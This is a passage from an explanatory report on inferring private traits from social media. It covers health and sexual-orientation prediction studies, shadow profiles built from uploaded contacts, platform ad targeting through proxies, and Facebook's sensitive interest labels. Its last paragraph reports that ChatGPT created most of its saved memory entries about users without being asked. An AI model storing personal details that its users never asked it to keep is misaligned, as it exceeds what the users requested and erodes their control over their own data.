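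Other signals differed between the two studies. Depressed users on Twitter posted 38% less than the comparison group, whereas the future patients on Facebook wrote more than the others, so a rule that depressed people post less would have pointed the wrong way in the second study. The depressed Twitter users were also more active at night, but the timing of posts on Facebook was almost useless as a predictor, with an AUC of 0.54.

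Eichstaedt and colleagues describe their model as about as accurate as the questionnaires doctors use for screening. The questionnaire figures come from a separate study of 1,551 elderly adults, which compared questionnaire results with insurance claims. The comparison with the model is rough because the emergency patients were a different population. It may also make the model look better than it should, because some disagreements between the questionnaires and the claims may be due to errors in the claims.

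### Diabetes, pregnancy and 19 other conditions

*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 21 groups of conditions in 999 patients, who had written about 20 million words. Several researchers worked on both studies, and the patients came from the same recruitment effort, so the results are not independent. For each condition, the researchers compared a model that used Facebook language with one that used only age, sex and race.

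Language predicted all 21 conditions better than chance. It predicted 10 of them better than the demographic model did, and combining the two improved on demographics alone for 18. The AUC was 0.79 for pregnancy (among women), 0.74 for diabetes, 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses. The patients' body-mass index, a standard risk factor for diabetes, predicted diabetes with an AUC of 0.64.

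Merchant and colleagues used each patient's whole timeline, up to five years of posts, including those written after diagnosis, so none of these results is a forecast. Some of the posts behind the pregnancy figure may well have been birth announcements. The study shows that a person's posts contain information about their medical record, which matters for privacy whether the posts came before or after the diagnosis, but it provides little evidence on whether anyone could have predicted the diagnosis.

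Some of the links also look fragile. Patients in the top quarter for a topic made up of words like "god", "family" and "pray" were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as those in the bottom quarter. Only 49 patients had diabetes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to infinity, presumably because the bottom quarter contained almost no diabetic patients. The patients in the sample were 76% female and 71% Black, and all came from one city's health system. Merchant and colleagues warn that the link with religious language may be specific to these patients and that other populations may need their own models.

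*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* concerns first psychiatric hospitalisations. Its models used Facebook activity to distinguish people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders or mood disorders from healthy volunteers, and could do so with data from more than a year before the hospital stay. Some differences grew as the hospitalisation approached. Because the comparison was with healthy volunteers, the results don't show that a model could predict which people in a group who are all unwell will need to be hospitalised.

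Prediction from ordinary posts seems to have improved only slowly since then. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) lists earlier results from Facebook posts for comparison with its own method. For a recorded diagnosis of depression, it still cites the 0.72 from 2018. For the severity of depression, it cites a correlation of 0.39 in a sample of 1,000 people. The paper's own method asks people to describe their mood in their own words and has a language model score the answers. This may turn out to be the better tool for a clinic, but it needs the person's cooperation, whereas posts pose a privacy problem because they can be analyzed without it.

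### Faces and sexual orientation

In 2018 Kosinski and Yilun Wang, both then at Stanford University, reported in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* that a neural network could tell gay from straight faces better than people could. They used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on a US dating website, all of white people who had stated whether they were gay or straight. VGG-Face, an existing neural network for recognising the same person in different pictures, converted each face into a list of numbers, and they fitted a model to predict orientation from those numbers.

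The AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. Human judges who looked at the same photographs scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

As with Likes, these figures describe pairs of one gay and one straight person. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to their critics, shows what the best figure for men means in a group of 1,000, of whom 70 are gay. Of the 100 men the model ranked most likely to be gay, 47 were gay. Of the top 10, nine were. The model therefore can't sort a whole population reliably, but it can produce a short list that is mostly correct.

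Two large American gay rights organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the study "junk science". Critics quoted in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, object that Wang and Kosinski removed some users at random to balance the groups, which left room for choices that might affect the result. The lasting dispute, however, is about which cues the model used.

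Wang and Kosinski thought that much of what their model detected was the shape of the face. In their photographs, gay men tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians tended to have larger jaws than straight women. A second model, which used only the positions of facial features, scored 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women with five photographs, and the outline of the face alone scored 0.75 and 0.63. They noted that these findings fit the theory that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial development.

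### Grooming, glasses and the angle of the camera

Two Google researchers and a Princeton psychologist made the most detailed objection. For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians. Gay men and lesbians were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Among men under 31, who are common on dating sites, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee.

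The researchers then tried to guess women's orientation from the answers. Given one gay and one straight woman, they could identify the straight one 63% of the time by choosing the one who wore eyeshadow, and tossing a coin if both or neither did. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%. The neural network was right 71% of the time using a single photograph.

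They attributed the differences in face shape to camera angle. A picture taken from slightly below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and one taken from above does the reverse. If straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above, the average faces would differ as Wang and Kosinski reported, even with no difference in bone structure. VGG-Face is meant to recognise a person in any pose, but its output still depends partly on the angle. A researcher in New Zealand used that output to identify which of 576 test faces were turned to the right, and classified all of them correctly.

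The survey shows that presentation carries enough information to match the model's score for women, but not that the model used this information. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, for whom the model did better. Kosinski and Wang answer that they removed the backgrounds, that the model also worked on Facebook pictures, and that an outline of the face contains no make-up. The first two points don't help much, because removing the background leaves the make-up visible and people choose their own Facebook pictures too. The third is stronger, but an outline still changes with the camera angle.

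In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) tested several of these explanations on 20,910 new photographs from dating websites, without restricting them by race or country.

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial features | 62% | 72% |
| Highly blurred image | 63% | 72% |

The network again predicted orientation better than chance, but it was more accurate for women than for men, the reverse of the original result. Leuner found no correlation between orientation and the angle of the head, which counts against the camera explanation. The models also still predicted orientation after Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair.

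The results from blurred images, by contrast, suggest that the predictions may not depend on facial structure. Heavy blurring removes the shape of the jaw and nose and leaves little more than the main colours of the face and its immediate surroundings, yet the model that used these images did as well as the one that used facial features. Skin tone, lighting, make-up or the kind of place where people take their pictures could all contribute to that result. Leuner also ran the models on portraits in which the critics had posed as gay and straight stereotypes, and found that the changes did not alter the predictions, but this is weak evidence because the portraits showed so few people. Leuner concluded that it was still unclear whether the predictions relied on facial structure or on grooming and lifestyle.

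Kosinski and Wang count a second study, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), as a successful replication. But it is by another researcher named Wang, whose title emphasizes how people present themselves in the photos they post.

### Political views and photographs taken in a laboratory

Photographs that people choose themselves can't cleanly separate the two explanations, because everything in them varies at once. Kosinski's later study, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), came closer, although it also used self-chosen pictures. They showed more than a million people from Facebook and a dating website in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given one liberal and one conservative, the algorithm told them apart 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges. When the two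 people were of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm was right 69% of the time.

For a study published in *American Psychologist* in 2024, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory, facing the camera with a neutral expression, no make-up or jewellery, and their hair pulled back. An algorithm's predictions from the photographs correlated with the participants' political views at 0.22 after the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21.

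So some signal seems to remain when grooming, pose and camera angle are held constant. It is small, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in political views. When the researchers applied the same model to ordinary photographs of politicians, the correlation dropped to about 0.13. The result concerns politics and may not carry over to sexual orientation.

### Whether the mechanism matters for privacy

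Kosinski and Wang argue that the risk to gay people is not necessarily smaller if the predictions rely entirely on grooming and style, because people make many of these choices without thinking and might have to change how they live to remove the clues. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concerns remain, but see them as a problem of mass surveillance more than of AI. Leuner adds that even a program no better than a human judge would be a new kind of threat, because it can process far more photographs than any person could.

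This seems right for someone who is openly gay among friends but would be in danger if the authorities in their country found out. Such a person may dress and pose much like the people on the dating site, and a model could detect the resemblance whatever its cause.

The mechanism matters more for someone who hides their orientation from everyone. They can't hide a signal that comes from facial bone structure, but if the signal comes from presentation, a man who takes care to look like his straight colleagues may reveal little to the model. As with the study of Likes, the research can't settle this, because the photographs in Wang and Kosinski's main sample and in Leuner's came from dating profiles, where people are open about whom they want to meet.

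## Predicting a person from friends and contacts, including people without an account

People can withhold their own likes, posts and photographs, but either friend can reveal a friendship. Friendships help predict personal attributes because of homophily, the tendency of connected people to resemble each other. Friends are more likely than strangers to share a home town, an age or a political party, so what people state about themselves is also evidence about their friends.

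### A vote among friends

The simplest way to use homophily is to let a person's friends vote. The analyst takes the friends who have stated the attribute and calculates what share of them have it, giving closer friends more weight:

share = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if friend i has the attribute and 0 if not, and wᵢ is that friend's weight. One possible weight is the number of friends that friend i and the person being predicted have in common. Suppose Maya has not stated her party, but five of her friends have.

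| Friend | Party | Friends in common with Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Democrat | 12 |
| Bo | Democrat | 8 |
| Carl | Republican | 3 |
| Dee | Republican | 1 |
| Eli | Republican | 1 |

A plain count gives two Democrats out of five, or 40%, so the prediction would be Republican. Weighting the votes raises the Democratic share to 20/25, or 80%, so the prediction becomes Democrat. This 80% is a share of the weighted votes, not the probability that Maya is a Democrat.

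A majority vote doesn't work for a rare attribute. If gay men make up 1% of a typical straight man's friends and 7% of a typical gay man's, the vote labels both men straight. A fitted model can still use the difference between 1% and 7%.

Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a model that predicted sexual orientation from Facebook friends for a class project called Gaydar, which they published in 2009. Marcus (2009) reported in *‘Too much information’* that they analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles of MIT students and alumni and found that the share of friends who were gay men was between 3 and 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men. FlowingData, a blog about data, put the average at around seven times. The students fitted a logistic regression to this share, but it worked less well for lesbians and bisexual people.

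Of the men who had stated their orientation, 1,544 were straight, 33 gay and 21 bisexual, according to the technology site DaniWeb. The students also ran the program on men who had not stated their orientation on Facebook. They knew that ten of these men were gay, and the program predicted this for all ten.

The ten correct predictions are a small piece of evidence of a kind missing from the studies of Likes and faces, which tested only people who had stated their orientation. But a program that called every man gay would also have got all ten right, and the students could not check all of their other predictions, as Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* noted. Men whose classmates know they are gay may also have more openly gay friends than men who have told nobody.

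Elena Zheleva and Lise Getoor's *To Join or Not to Join* (2009) uses group memberships as well as friendships to infer a person's attributes. The survey *Privacy in Social Media* (2018) describes this method. A related method first looks for communities, which are clusters of people with many links among themselves, and then assumes that people in the same community share attributes. It can therefore use evidence from people who are not direct friends of the target.

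### What an address book reveals about people without accounts

All of these methods need a list of the target's friends, and contact uploads can supply part of that list even for someone who has never joined. When a new member lets an app read the address book on their phone, the platform receives names, numbers and email addresses, including some that match no existing account. If five members upload the same unmatched number, the platform can tell that one person without an account knows all five of them, and it can predict that person's attributes from theirs.

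A shadow profile is built from other people's data and covers either a person without an account or facts that a user withheld. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) calls the first kind a full shadow profile and the second a partial one.

There is good evidence that Facebook stored contact details obtained from other users. In 2013 a bug exposed private information about 6 million users, and some of them noticed that Facebook held their mobile numbers, according to Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*. The numbers came from contact lists that other users had shared. According to Sarigol and colleagues, Facebook officials argued that this did not breach privacy because members had submitted the data voluntarily.

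The incident concerned phone numbers and email addresses of account holders, and it doesn't show that Facebook predicted traits of people without accounts. Sarigol and colleagues state that they have no evidence of shadow profiles in actual use. Their study, like the others here, tests whether a platform could build them.

### Predicting which non-members know each other

Inferences about people who never joined are hard to test because researchers have no ground truth for them. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) simulated non-members using Facebook friendships among students at five US universities. They treated each university as a complete society, labelled some students as members and the rest as non-members, hid every friendship between two non-members, and assumed that a certain share of the members had uploaded their address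 books.

Nobody knows exactly how people come to join a platform, so the researchers repeated the exercise with five rules for how students joined. Under one rule each student joined independently, and under another all of a member's friends joined, then all of theirs, and so on. For each pair of non-members who had a contact in common, the researchers calculated features such as the number of shared contacts and how closely those contacts were linked to each other. A model trained on four universities then predicted the friendships at the fifth.

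*You are who knows you*, a shorter account of the same work, reports an AUC above 0.85 at four of the five universities, under every joining rule but one, when at least half of the students were members and at least 40% of the members had uploaded their contacts. The fifth university, Caltech, had by far the smallest and densest network. Accuracy generally rose with the share of students who were members and the share of members who had uploaded their contacts.

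Even with an AUC of 0.85, most predicted friendships can be wrong, because very few pairs of students are friends. At four of the universities, there were at most 3 pairs of friends for every 100 pairs who were not friends, and sometimes far fewer. Horvát and colleagues therefore also selected as many of the highest-ranked pairs as there were real friendships and counted how many were correct. At three universities, at least 40% were correct under three of the joining rules. That is far better than chance, but more than half of the selected pairs could still be wrong.

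Horvát and colleagues assume that people who stay off Facebook have friendship patterns like those of people who join. They cite two surveys of students that found differences between users and non-users in age, ethnicity and gender but none in social trust or privacy concerns. Neither survey measured how sociable the two groups were. The assumed shares were plausible at the time, when Facebook still asked new members for their email password to import their contacts.

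### Predicting traits of people who had not yet joined

David Garcia and colleagues used the real history of Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, instead of a simulated one. The Internet Archive saved Friendster's public pages before its social features closed. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so a researcher can pick any moment in the network's growth, treat everyone who joined later as a non-user, and check predictions about them against the profiles they eventually wrote.

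Sarigol and colleagues used 3.4 million public profiles with 11 million friendships between them. They first studied partial shadow profiles, using about a million users who had stated an interest in dating men, women or both. They hid this information for some users and predicted it from the profiles of people up to three steps away in the network. The predictions improved as more of the other users disclosed their orientation, but the improvement varied in size between groups.

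To measure it they used Cohen's kappa, which compares a model's agreement with the truth to the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the predictions are no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means they are perfect. As the share of users who disclosed grew, kappa rose 12 times as fast for gay men as for straight men, but hardly rose for lesbians. Up to 60% of the women the model labelled lesbian were lesbian, but it found only 2 to 4% of the lesbians in the data.

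The results for non-users were weaker than the idea of a shadow profile suggests. When 60% of people were in the network and 90% of them shared their contacts, the model assigned 52% of non-users with at least one friend in the network to the correct one of six groups. Guessing "straight man" every time would have done almost as well if the mix was similar to that in the first experiment, where straight men made up 47% of users. The model identified only 9% of gay male non-users when about a tenth of their known friends were gay men, but it did clearly better when that proportion was between 20% and 50%.

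Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, returned to the Friendster data and added relationship status. The more people had joined and the more of them shared their contacts, the better the predictions about non-users became, and the two effects multiplied each other. Simple arithmetic suggests why. The number of a non-user's friends whom the platform can consult is roughly

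friends × share who have joined × share of those who upload

For someone with 40 friends, shares of 25% and 40% give 4 known contacts. Doubling both shares gives 16, four times as many.

Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, tried the same test on a network that was still running. They drew 1,017 users at random and collected the 68,447 people those users had mentioned at least four times. They predicted where someone lived by an unweighted vote, choosing the most common city among the contacts who had joined Twitter earlier and had used its mobile app.

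Half of the predictions were within 68.7 km of the right place, and 32% had the right city. When the researchers ran the same vote among randomly chosen users, the median error was 6,309 km. This baseline is weak because the random users came from all over the world, while most contacts live in the same country as the person. Methods that use full information are a better comparison, and their errors are typically 28 to 57 km. A few friends can therefore be nearly as informative about location as the person's own account.

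Biographies were much harder to predict. Garcia and colleagues converted each user's biography into numbers and predicted those numbers from the average of the contacts' biographies. Across all users, this did no better than averaging the biographies of random people. It beat chance only for users with more contacts than average.

The Twitter test probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. It assumes that everyone who ever posted from the mobile app, 78% of the users in the data, shared their contacts. It also takes friendships from messages sent after the person joined, so some of those contacts may have met the person on Twitter and would not have had the person's number beforehand. Everyone in both the Friendster and the Twitter data eventually joined, so the studies provide no direct evidence on people who never do.

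### How much a person's contacts reveal about their next word

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2019) estimates how often an ideal predictor could name the next word a Twitter user would write. The study used about 31 million tweets from 927 users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most often. It estimates that 95% of the achievable accuracy is available from a user's contacts alone. The study made no actual predictions, of personal traits or anything else.

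The estimate starts from the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits, given the words so far. Bagrow and colleagues calculated it from repetition:

h = N log₂N / ΣΛᵢ

N is the number of words in the text, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of words starting at position i that has not appeared earlier. If someone has written "good morning everyone" and now writes "good morning all", the shortest new run starting at "good" is three words long. People who repeat themselves have longer runs and therefore a lower entropy rate. In a text of 10,000 words, an average run of two words gives an entropy rate of about 6.6 bits, which was typical of these users. At that rate, the next word is as uncertain as a random choice among 97 words.

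Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If a guesser is right with probability Π and the person uses z different words, then

h ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(z − 1)

where H(Π) = −Π log₂Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second covers the wrong guesses, after which the answer could be any of the other words. A guesser who was almost always right would make the right-hand side very small, so a high entropy rate rules such a guesser out. The largest Π that satisfies the inequality is called the predictability. With 5,000 words and 6.6 bits it is about 54%, and the average over the 927 users was 53%.

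To measure what contacts reveal about a user, Bagrow and colleagues searched the contacts' earlier tweets, instead of the user's own, for each run of words in the user's tweets. Adding the closest contact's tweets to the user's past tweets raised predictability by only 1.9%, roughly as much as the user's last few hours of tweets did. With eight or nine contacts and none of the user's own text, predictability matched that from the user's past tweets. It was still rising at 15 contacts, the most in the data, so the researchers fitted a curve and extended it to an unlimited number of contacts.

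| Text available to an ideal guesser | Limit on correct guesses of the next word |
|---|---|
| Unrelated accounts | 51.2% |
| The user's contacts | 60.8% |
| The user's contacts and the user's own past | 64.0% |

The 95% is one extrapolated upper limit divided by another (60.8/64.0), and a real program could fall well short of either limit. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of such limits, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing them with the accuracy of existing methods to see how much room for improvement remains. Bagrow and colleagues did not build a predictor, so their study has no such comparison.

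The first row of the table matters most for interpreting the headline because it shows that, by the same calculation, complete strangers supply 80% of the achievable accuracy (51.2 / 64.0). Most of what an ideal guesser gets right comes from the ordinary regularities of English and from topics that everyone is discussing. Knowing the contacts adds 9.6 percentage points, and the user's own text adds another 3.2. Contacts therefore do provide information, and more than the user's own past adds beyond them, but much less than "95%" suggests.

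The signal also concerns only words. Bagrow and colleagues argue that a model able to imitate a user's writing could reveal their politics by showing how likely they are to make certain statements. That may be so, but correctly predicting common phrases such as "of the" and "good morning" does not reveal someone's religion or health, and the study did not test predictions of any such attribute.

Extending the results from users to people who have left or never joined is even less well supported. The researchers identified each user's contacts from the user's own mentions, which someone who never joined doesn't have. Contacts who often mentioned the user were also more informative, and many of the tweets mentioning the user would not exist if the user were absent. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that leaving a platform can change how a person's contacts behave, and call for experiments on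 this.

### Why one person's refusal does not settle the matter

Kosinski and colleagues ended their study of Likes by hoping for "an individually controlled balance" between the benefits and dangers of such data. Garcia quotes this passage and objects that individuals can't control data that other people hold. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Marcus that people should hide their lists of friends. But Jernigan and Mistree had got past that setting by belonging to the same MIT network as the people they studied. People who hide their lists also still appear on the lists of friends who haven't hidden theirs.

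Someone without an account has even less say. A member who uploads an address book agrees to the platform's terms, but the people listed in it may never learn of the upload. Horvát and colleagues call this sharing "unilateral" and "non-consensual". Garcia and colleagues compare it to an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it, and conclude that privacy is partly collective. The law usually treats consent as an agreement between one person and one company, which leaves such people out.

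The argument about consent seems right even if the predictions are poor, because the person in the address book had no chance to refuse. The harm depends on what the contacts reveal. The evidence that they are revealing is strong for where someone lives, moderate for the orientation of gay men who have many gay friends, and close to nil for the orientation of lesbians on Friendster or the biography of a typical Twitter user.

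Withholding one's own data can still help, especially for someone who has few contacts on the platform or whose contacts are unlike them. But people can't easily tell whether they are in that position, because it depends on how many of their friends have joined and uploaded their contacts, and on what those friends have stated about themselves. Each friend also has little reason to hold back for their sake. If fifteen others have already uploaded a person's number, a sixteenth upload adds little, so refusing to upload it does little to protect that person.

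## What platforms infer and predict about their own users

Academic researchers who want to predict a trait have to find people who will take a questionnaire or share a medical record. Platforms mostly predict what their users will do next, such as what they will click or buy, how long they will watch and whether they will leave, and can often check a prediction within seconds. Their systems can also infer sensitive traits in the process.

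### How a system predicts the next action

Most of the nine companies that answered the FTC's orders said they used algorithms to choose what each user saw. Their models ranked content by how likely the user was to engage with it. The inputs included what the user had watched, searched for and commented on, how long they had spent on different content, their device and location, and what their friends and similar users were doing. Several companies said they often gave past activity the most weight.

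The system first turns this history into a vector, a list of numbers. Some of the numbers are counts, such as how many running videos someone watched this week. Others resemble the components that Kosinski and colleagues extracted from Likes. To compute these other numbers, the system gives every video a position, so that videos watched by the same people are close together, and then averages the positions of the videos the user watched.

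A model then converts the vector into a probability. In the simplest case it uses the same logistic formula as Target's pregnancy score could have used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value for an advertisement for shoes is −4, that watching running videos adds 1 and that having clicked on a similar advertisement adds 1.5. A user who has done both gets a click probability of 18%. The system shows her the advertisement, records whether she clicks, and adjusts each weight:

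new weight = old weight + η(y − p)x

Here y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability, x is the feature's value (1 for the starting value) and η sets the size of the step. With η at 0.1, a click raises the starting value and both weights by about 0.08, which brings her predicted probability of clicking to 22%. If she ignores the advertisement, it drops to 17%. Real systems take much smaller steps and use far more features, but they also get their ground truth from people's use of the service.

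Accurate predictions are worth money. If an advertiser pays only for clicks, the platform can estimate what it will earn from showing an ad by multiplying the bid by the probability of a click. A 50-cent bid with a 2% chance of a click is worth 1 cent, more than the 0.8 cents from a $2 bid with a 0.4% chance. Engineers can predict purchases or cancelled accounts instead by changing only which outcome the system records. The FTC found that even a company that sold no advertising used a model to identify users who were likely to buy a subscription.

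### Sensitive traits that nobody has named

None of this requires the platform to record users' religion or health. Suppose that 5% of a platform's users are Muslim, and that 4% of them click on an advertisement for halal groceries, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. Muslims then make up about 51% of the people who click. The model gives more weight to whatever those people have in common, perhaps certain recipe videos or an interest in Arabic lessons, and shows the advertisement to more users like them. It ends up selecting users largely by religion, although it was not designed to infer religion.

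A ban on targeting by named sensitive categories doesn't prevent targeting by proxy. FTC staff warn that categories that are harmless on their own can combine into a proxy for a sensitive one. Such proxies can also skew who sees job and housing ads.

Such a model still differs from a list of Muslims. Its weights may be spread over thousands of features, and an employee who wanted the list would have to work out which features tracked religion. The grocer can get closer to such a list with less work, because about half of the people who click through to its website are Muslim, compared with 5% of all users.

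Lookalike audiences let an advertiser reach users who resemble its existing customers. The advertiser uploads a customer list, usually email addresses or phone numbers that it has hashed, or turned into codes that are hard to reverse. The platform hashes its own users' details in the same way and looks for matching codes, so hashing hides the details from outsiders but doesn't prevent the match. The platform can then fit a model that separates the matched customers from other users, score everyone else, and offer the advertiser the highest scorers.

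A shop for diabetes supplies might upload a list of 1,000 customers to a platform with a million users, 10% of whom have diabetes. If the platform shows the shop's ad to the 10,000 users most similar to those customers, and 40% of those users have diabetes, the ad reaches 4,000 people with diabetes and 6,000 without it. An ad shown to 10,000 users chosen at random would reach about 1,000 people with diabetes. Neither the shop nor the platform has to mention health. As with Target's baby registry, a small number of known cases is enough to find others who are likely to share the attribute.

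The customer list can come from tracking code instead of an upload. In an example from the FTC, a medication app installs a social media company's code, which sends that company data on what the app's users do. At least one of the nine companies said it trained its advertising algorithms on data that advertisers had sent this way.

### What companies have told regulators

The FTC's orders covered 2019 and 2020. Most of the companies said they inferred facts about their users. The demographic facts they most often collected or inferred were age, gender and language. Some also inferred education, marital status, home ownership, household income percentile or the ages of a user's children, with categories such as "Parents with toddlers". Very few reported collecting or inferring race or ethnicity. Most said they prohibited targeting by sensitive categories, but they disagreed about which categories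 were sensitive.

Users could see little of this. The staff found only one company that let people download data showing how it had categorised them for advertising, and only one that claimed to offer a comprehensive way to opt out of having algorithms use their data.

Companies can also choose not to infer an attribute. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, noted that some companies said their systems could identify users aged 13 or 14 but not users under 13. American law imposes extra duties on services that know they are collecting data from children under 13, so these companies had a reason not to identify them.

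The companies were legally required to answer, which makes their admissions credible. Less can be concluded from what they left out, because staff complained of partial answers and stonewalling. The report also usually attributes a practice to "some" or "at least one" of the companies, so a reader can't tell which platform did what, and it gives little information about how accurate the inferences were.

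### A leaked document on future loyalty

According to *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (2018), based on a confidential Facebook document obtained by The Intercept, the company was offering advertisers a service called "loyalty prediction". Facebook would search its more than two billion users for people "at risk" of leaving one brand for a competitor, and give advertisers an audience of millions to try to win over before they switched.

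The document mentioned location, device and Wi-Fi details, video viewing, friendships and how closely users resembled their friends as possible inputs. It also mentioned gradient boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.

The Intercept linked the service to FBLearner Flow, Facebook's internal machine learning software. Facebook called this a mischaracterisation and denied using FBLearner Flow for marketing, but said it had been open about using machine learning for advertisements. It did not answer questions about which data went into the predictions. HuffPost UK's *Facebook Reportedly Uses AI To Predict Your Future* also quotes this line from Facebook's reply: "We don't claim to know what people think or feel". That is compatible with the leak, since a model can predict that someone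 will change car brands without representing their thoughts or feelings.

The document is good evidence that Facebook pitched such a service, but not that the service worked, because it was sales material and the article reports no accuracy figure. Accuracy would also be hard to judge from sales alone. If a customer who was predicted to leave sees the advertisements and stays, either the advertisements worked or the prediction was wrong. To tell which, Facebook would have to withhold the advertisements from a random part of the audience. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, told The Intercept that he feared predictions could become self-fulfilling because Facebook gains financially if they come true, but advertisers would buy this particular service to prevent the predicted departures.

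### Counting sensitive labels from outside

Facebook used to show users some of the interest labels it had assigned to them, so outsiders could count the labels. In *Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes*, González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018) collected them from 4,577 people who had installed the researchers' browser extension. The median user had 474 labels, and the whole group had 126,192 different ones.

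A program picked out 4,452 labels that resembled sensitive topics, and twelve privacy researchers then sorted them, with five votes on each label. They judged 2,092 to be potentially sensitive, mostly about politics, religion and health. According to Facebook's advertising tool, 73% of Facebook users in the European Union had at least one of the 500 most common of these in January 2018.

The 73% figure depends on the panel's judgment, so González Cabañas and colleagues also asked an expert from the Spanish data protection authority to check 20 of the labels. The expert confirmed all 20, and 42.9% of users had at least one of them.

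| Label | Share of EU Facebook users |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 14.3% |
| Bible | 12.1% |
| Veganism | 11.4% |
| Homosexuality | 6.8% |
| Islam | 5.7% |
| Communism | 0.9% |

These labels record users' interests rather than their traits. Far fewer than 14% of users could have been pregnant at one time, so some of those with the pregnancy label were presumably relatives, midwives or people who had clicked on an advertisement for prams. Most labels also required little inference. According to Facebook's explanations, 81% of the sensitive labels came from a Like and 16% from a click on an advertisement. Users had deliberately added only 0.03% of them.

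A label can still expose someone. One of the researchers, who had not stated his sexual orientation on Facebook, received an advertisement aimed at gay men and found that Facebook had listed "Homosexuality" among his interests. The team also spent €35 on advertisements that reached 26,458 users with labels such as Islam, socialism and homosexuality, which is direct evidence that Facebook sold access to such groups.

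Their estimate that an attacker could identify members of these groups for €0.015 each is much weaker. They assumed that 9% of people who saw an advertisement would enter their details on a fake prize page, a rate taken from a study of phishing emails. People who see an advertisement are probably much less likely to respond. The researchers also considered a rate a hundred times lower, which raises the cost to about €1.50 per person, still cheap for someone compiling a list.

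The figures predate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. A follow-up, *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019), extended the count to 197 countries in February 2019 and suggested that sensitive labels were still widespread.

### Whether users know, and whether they agree

In autumn 2018 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, directed 963 American Facebook users to the page that listed their interests. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) reports that 74% had not known the list existed. In a separate survey that year, 71% of American social media users thought a platform could easily work out their politics, and 65% thought the same about their religion. People seem to have suspected that platforms could make such inferences without knowing that Facebook already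 kept a list they could read. This lack of awareness may have persisted, since a 2023 Pew survey cited by the FTC found that 67% of American adults did not understand what companies do with their data.

After looking at their lists, 59% of the Facebook users called them accurate, including 13% who chose "very accurate", and 27% called them inaccurate. Facebook had given about half of the users a political label, and 73% of those people said it described them well. It did worst with moderates, 36% of whom disagreed with their label. Facebook also assigned 21% of users a "multicultural affinity", such as an interest in African American culture, and 57% of those users said they belonged to that group.

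A list of popular interests will fit many people fairly well, but Hitlin and Rainie did not test how many people would have accepted a stranger's list as a description of themselves. The ratings also do not measure the accuracy of Facebook's click predictions, which users could not see.

### Conversations with AI systems

A conversation with a chatbot may include a person's reason for being interested in a topic, which a Like does not show. In October 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the content and advertisements they saw. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target advertisements. This is Meta's stated policy, and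 like other bans on named categories, it may not stop a model from finding proxies for those topics in other conversations.

There is more outside evidence about ChatGPT, which can save notes about a user for later conversations. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 users who had requested their own data under the GDPR and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries about 65 of them. The researchers searched the messages just before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and found an explicit request for only 4% of the entries. They concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked.

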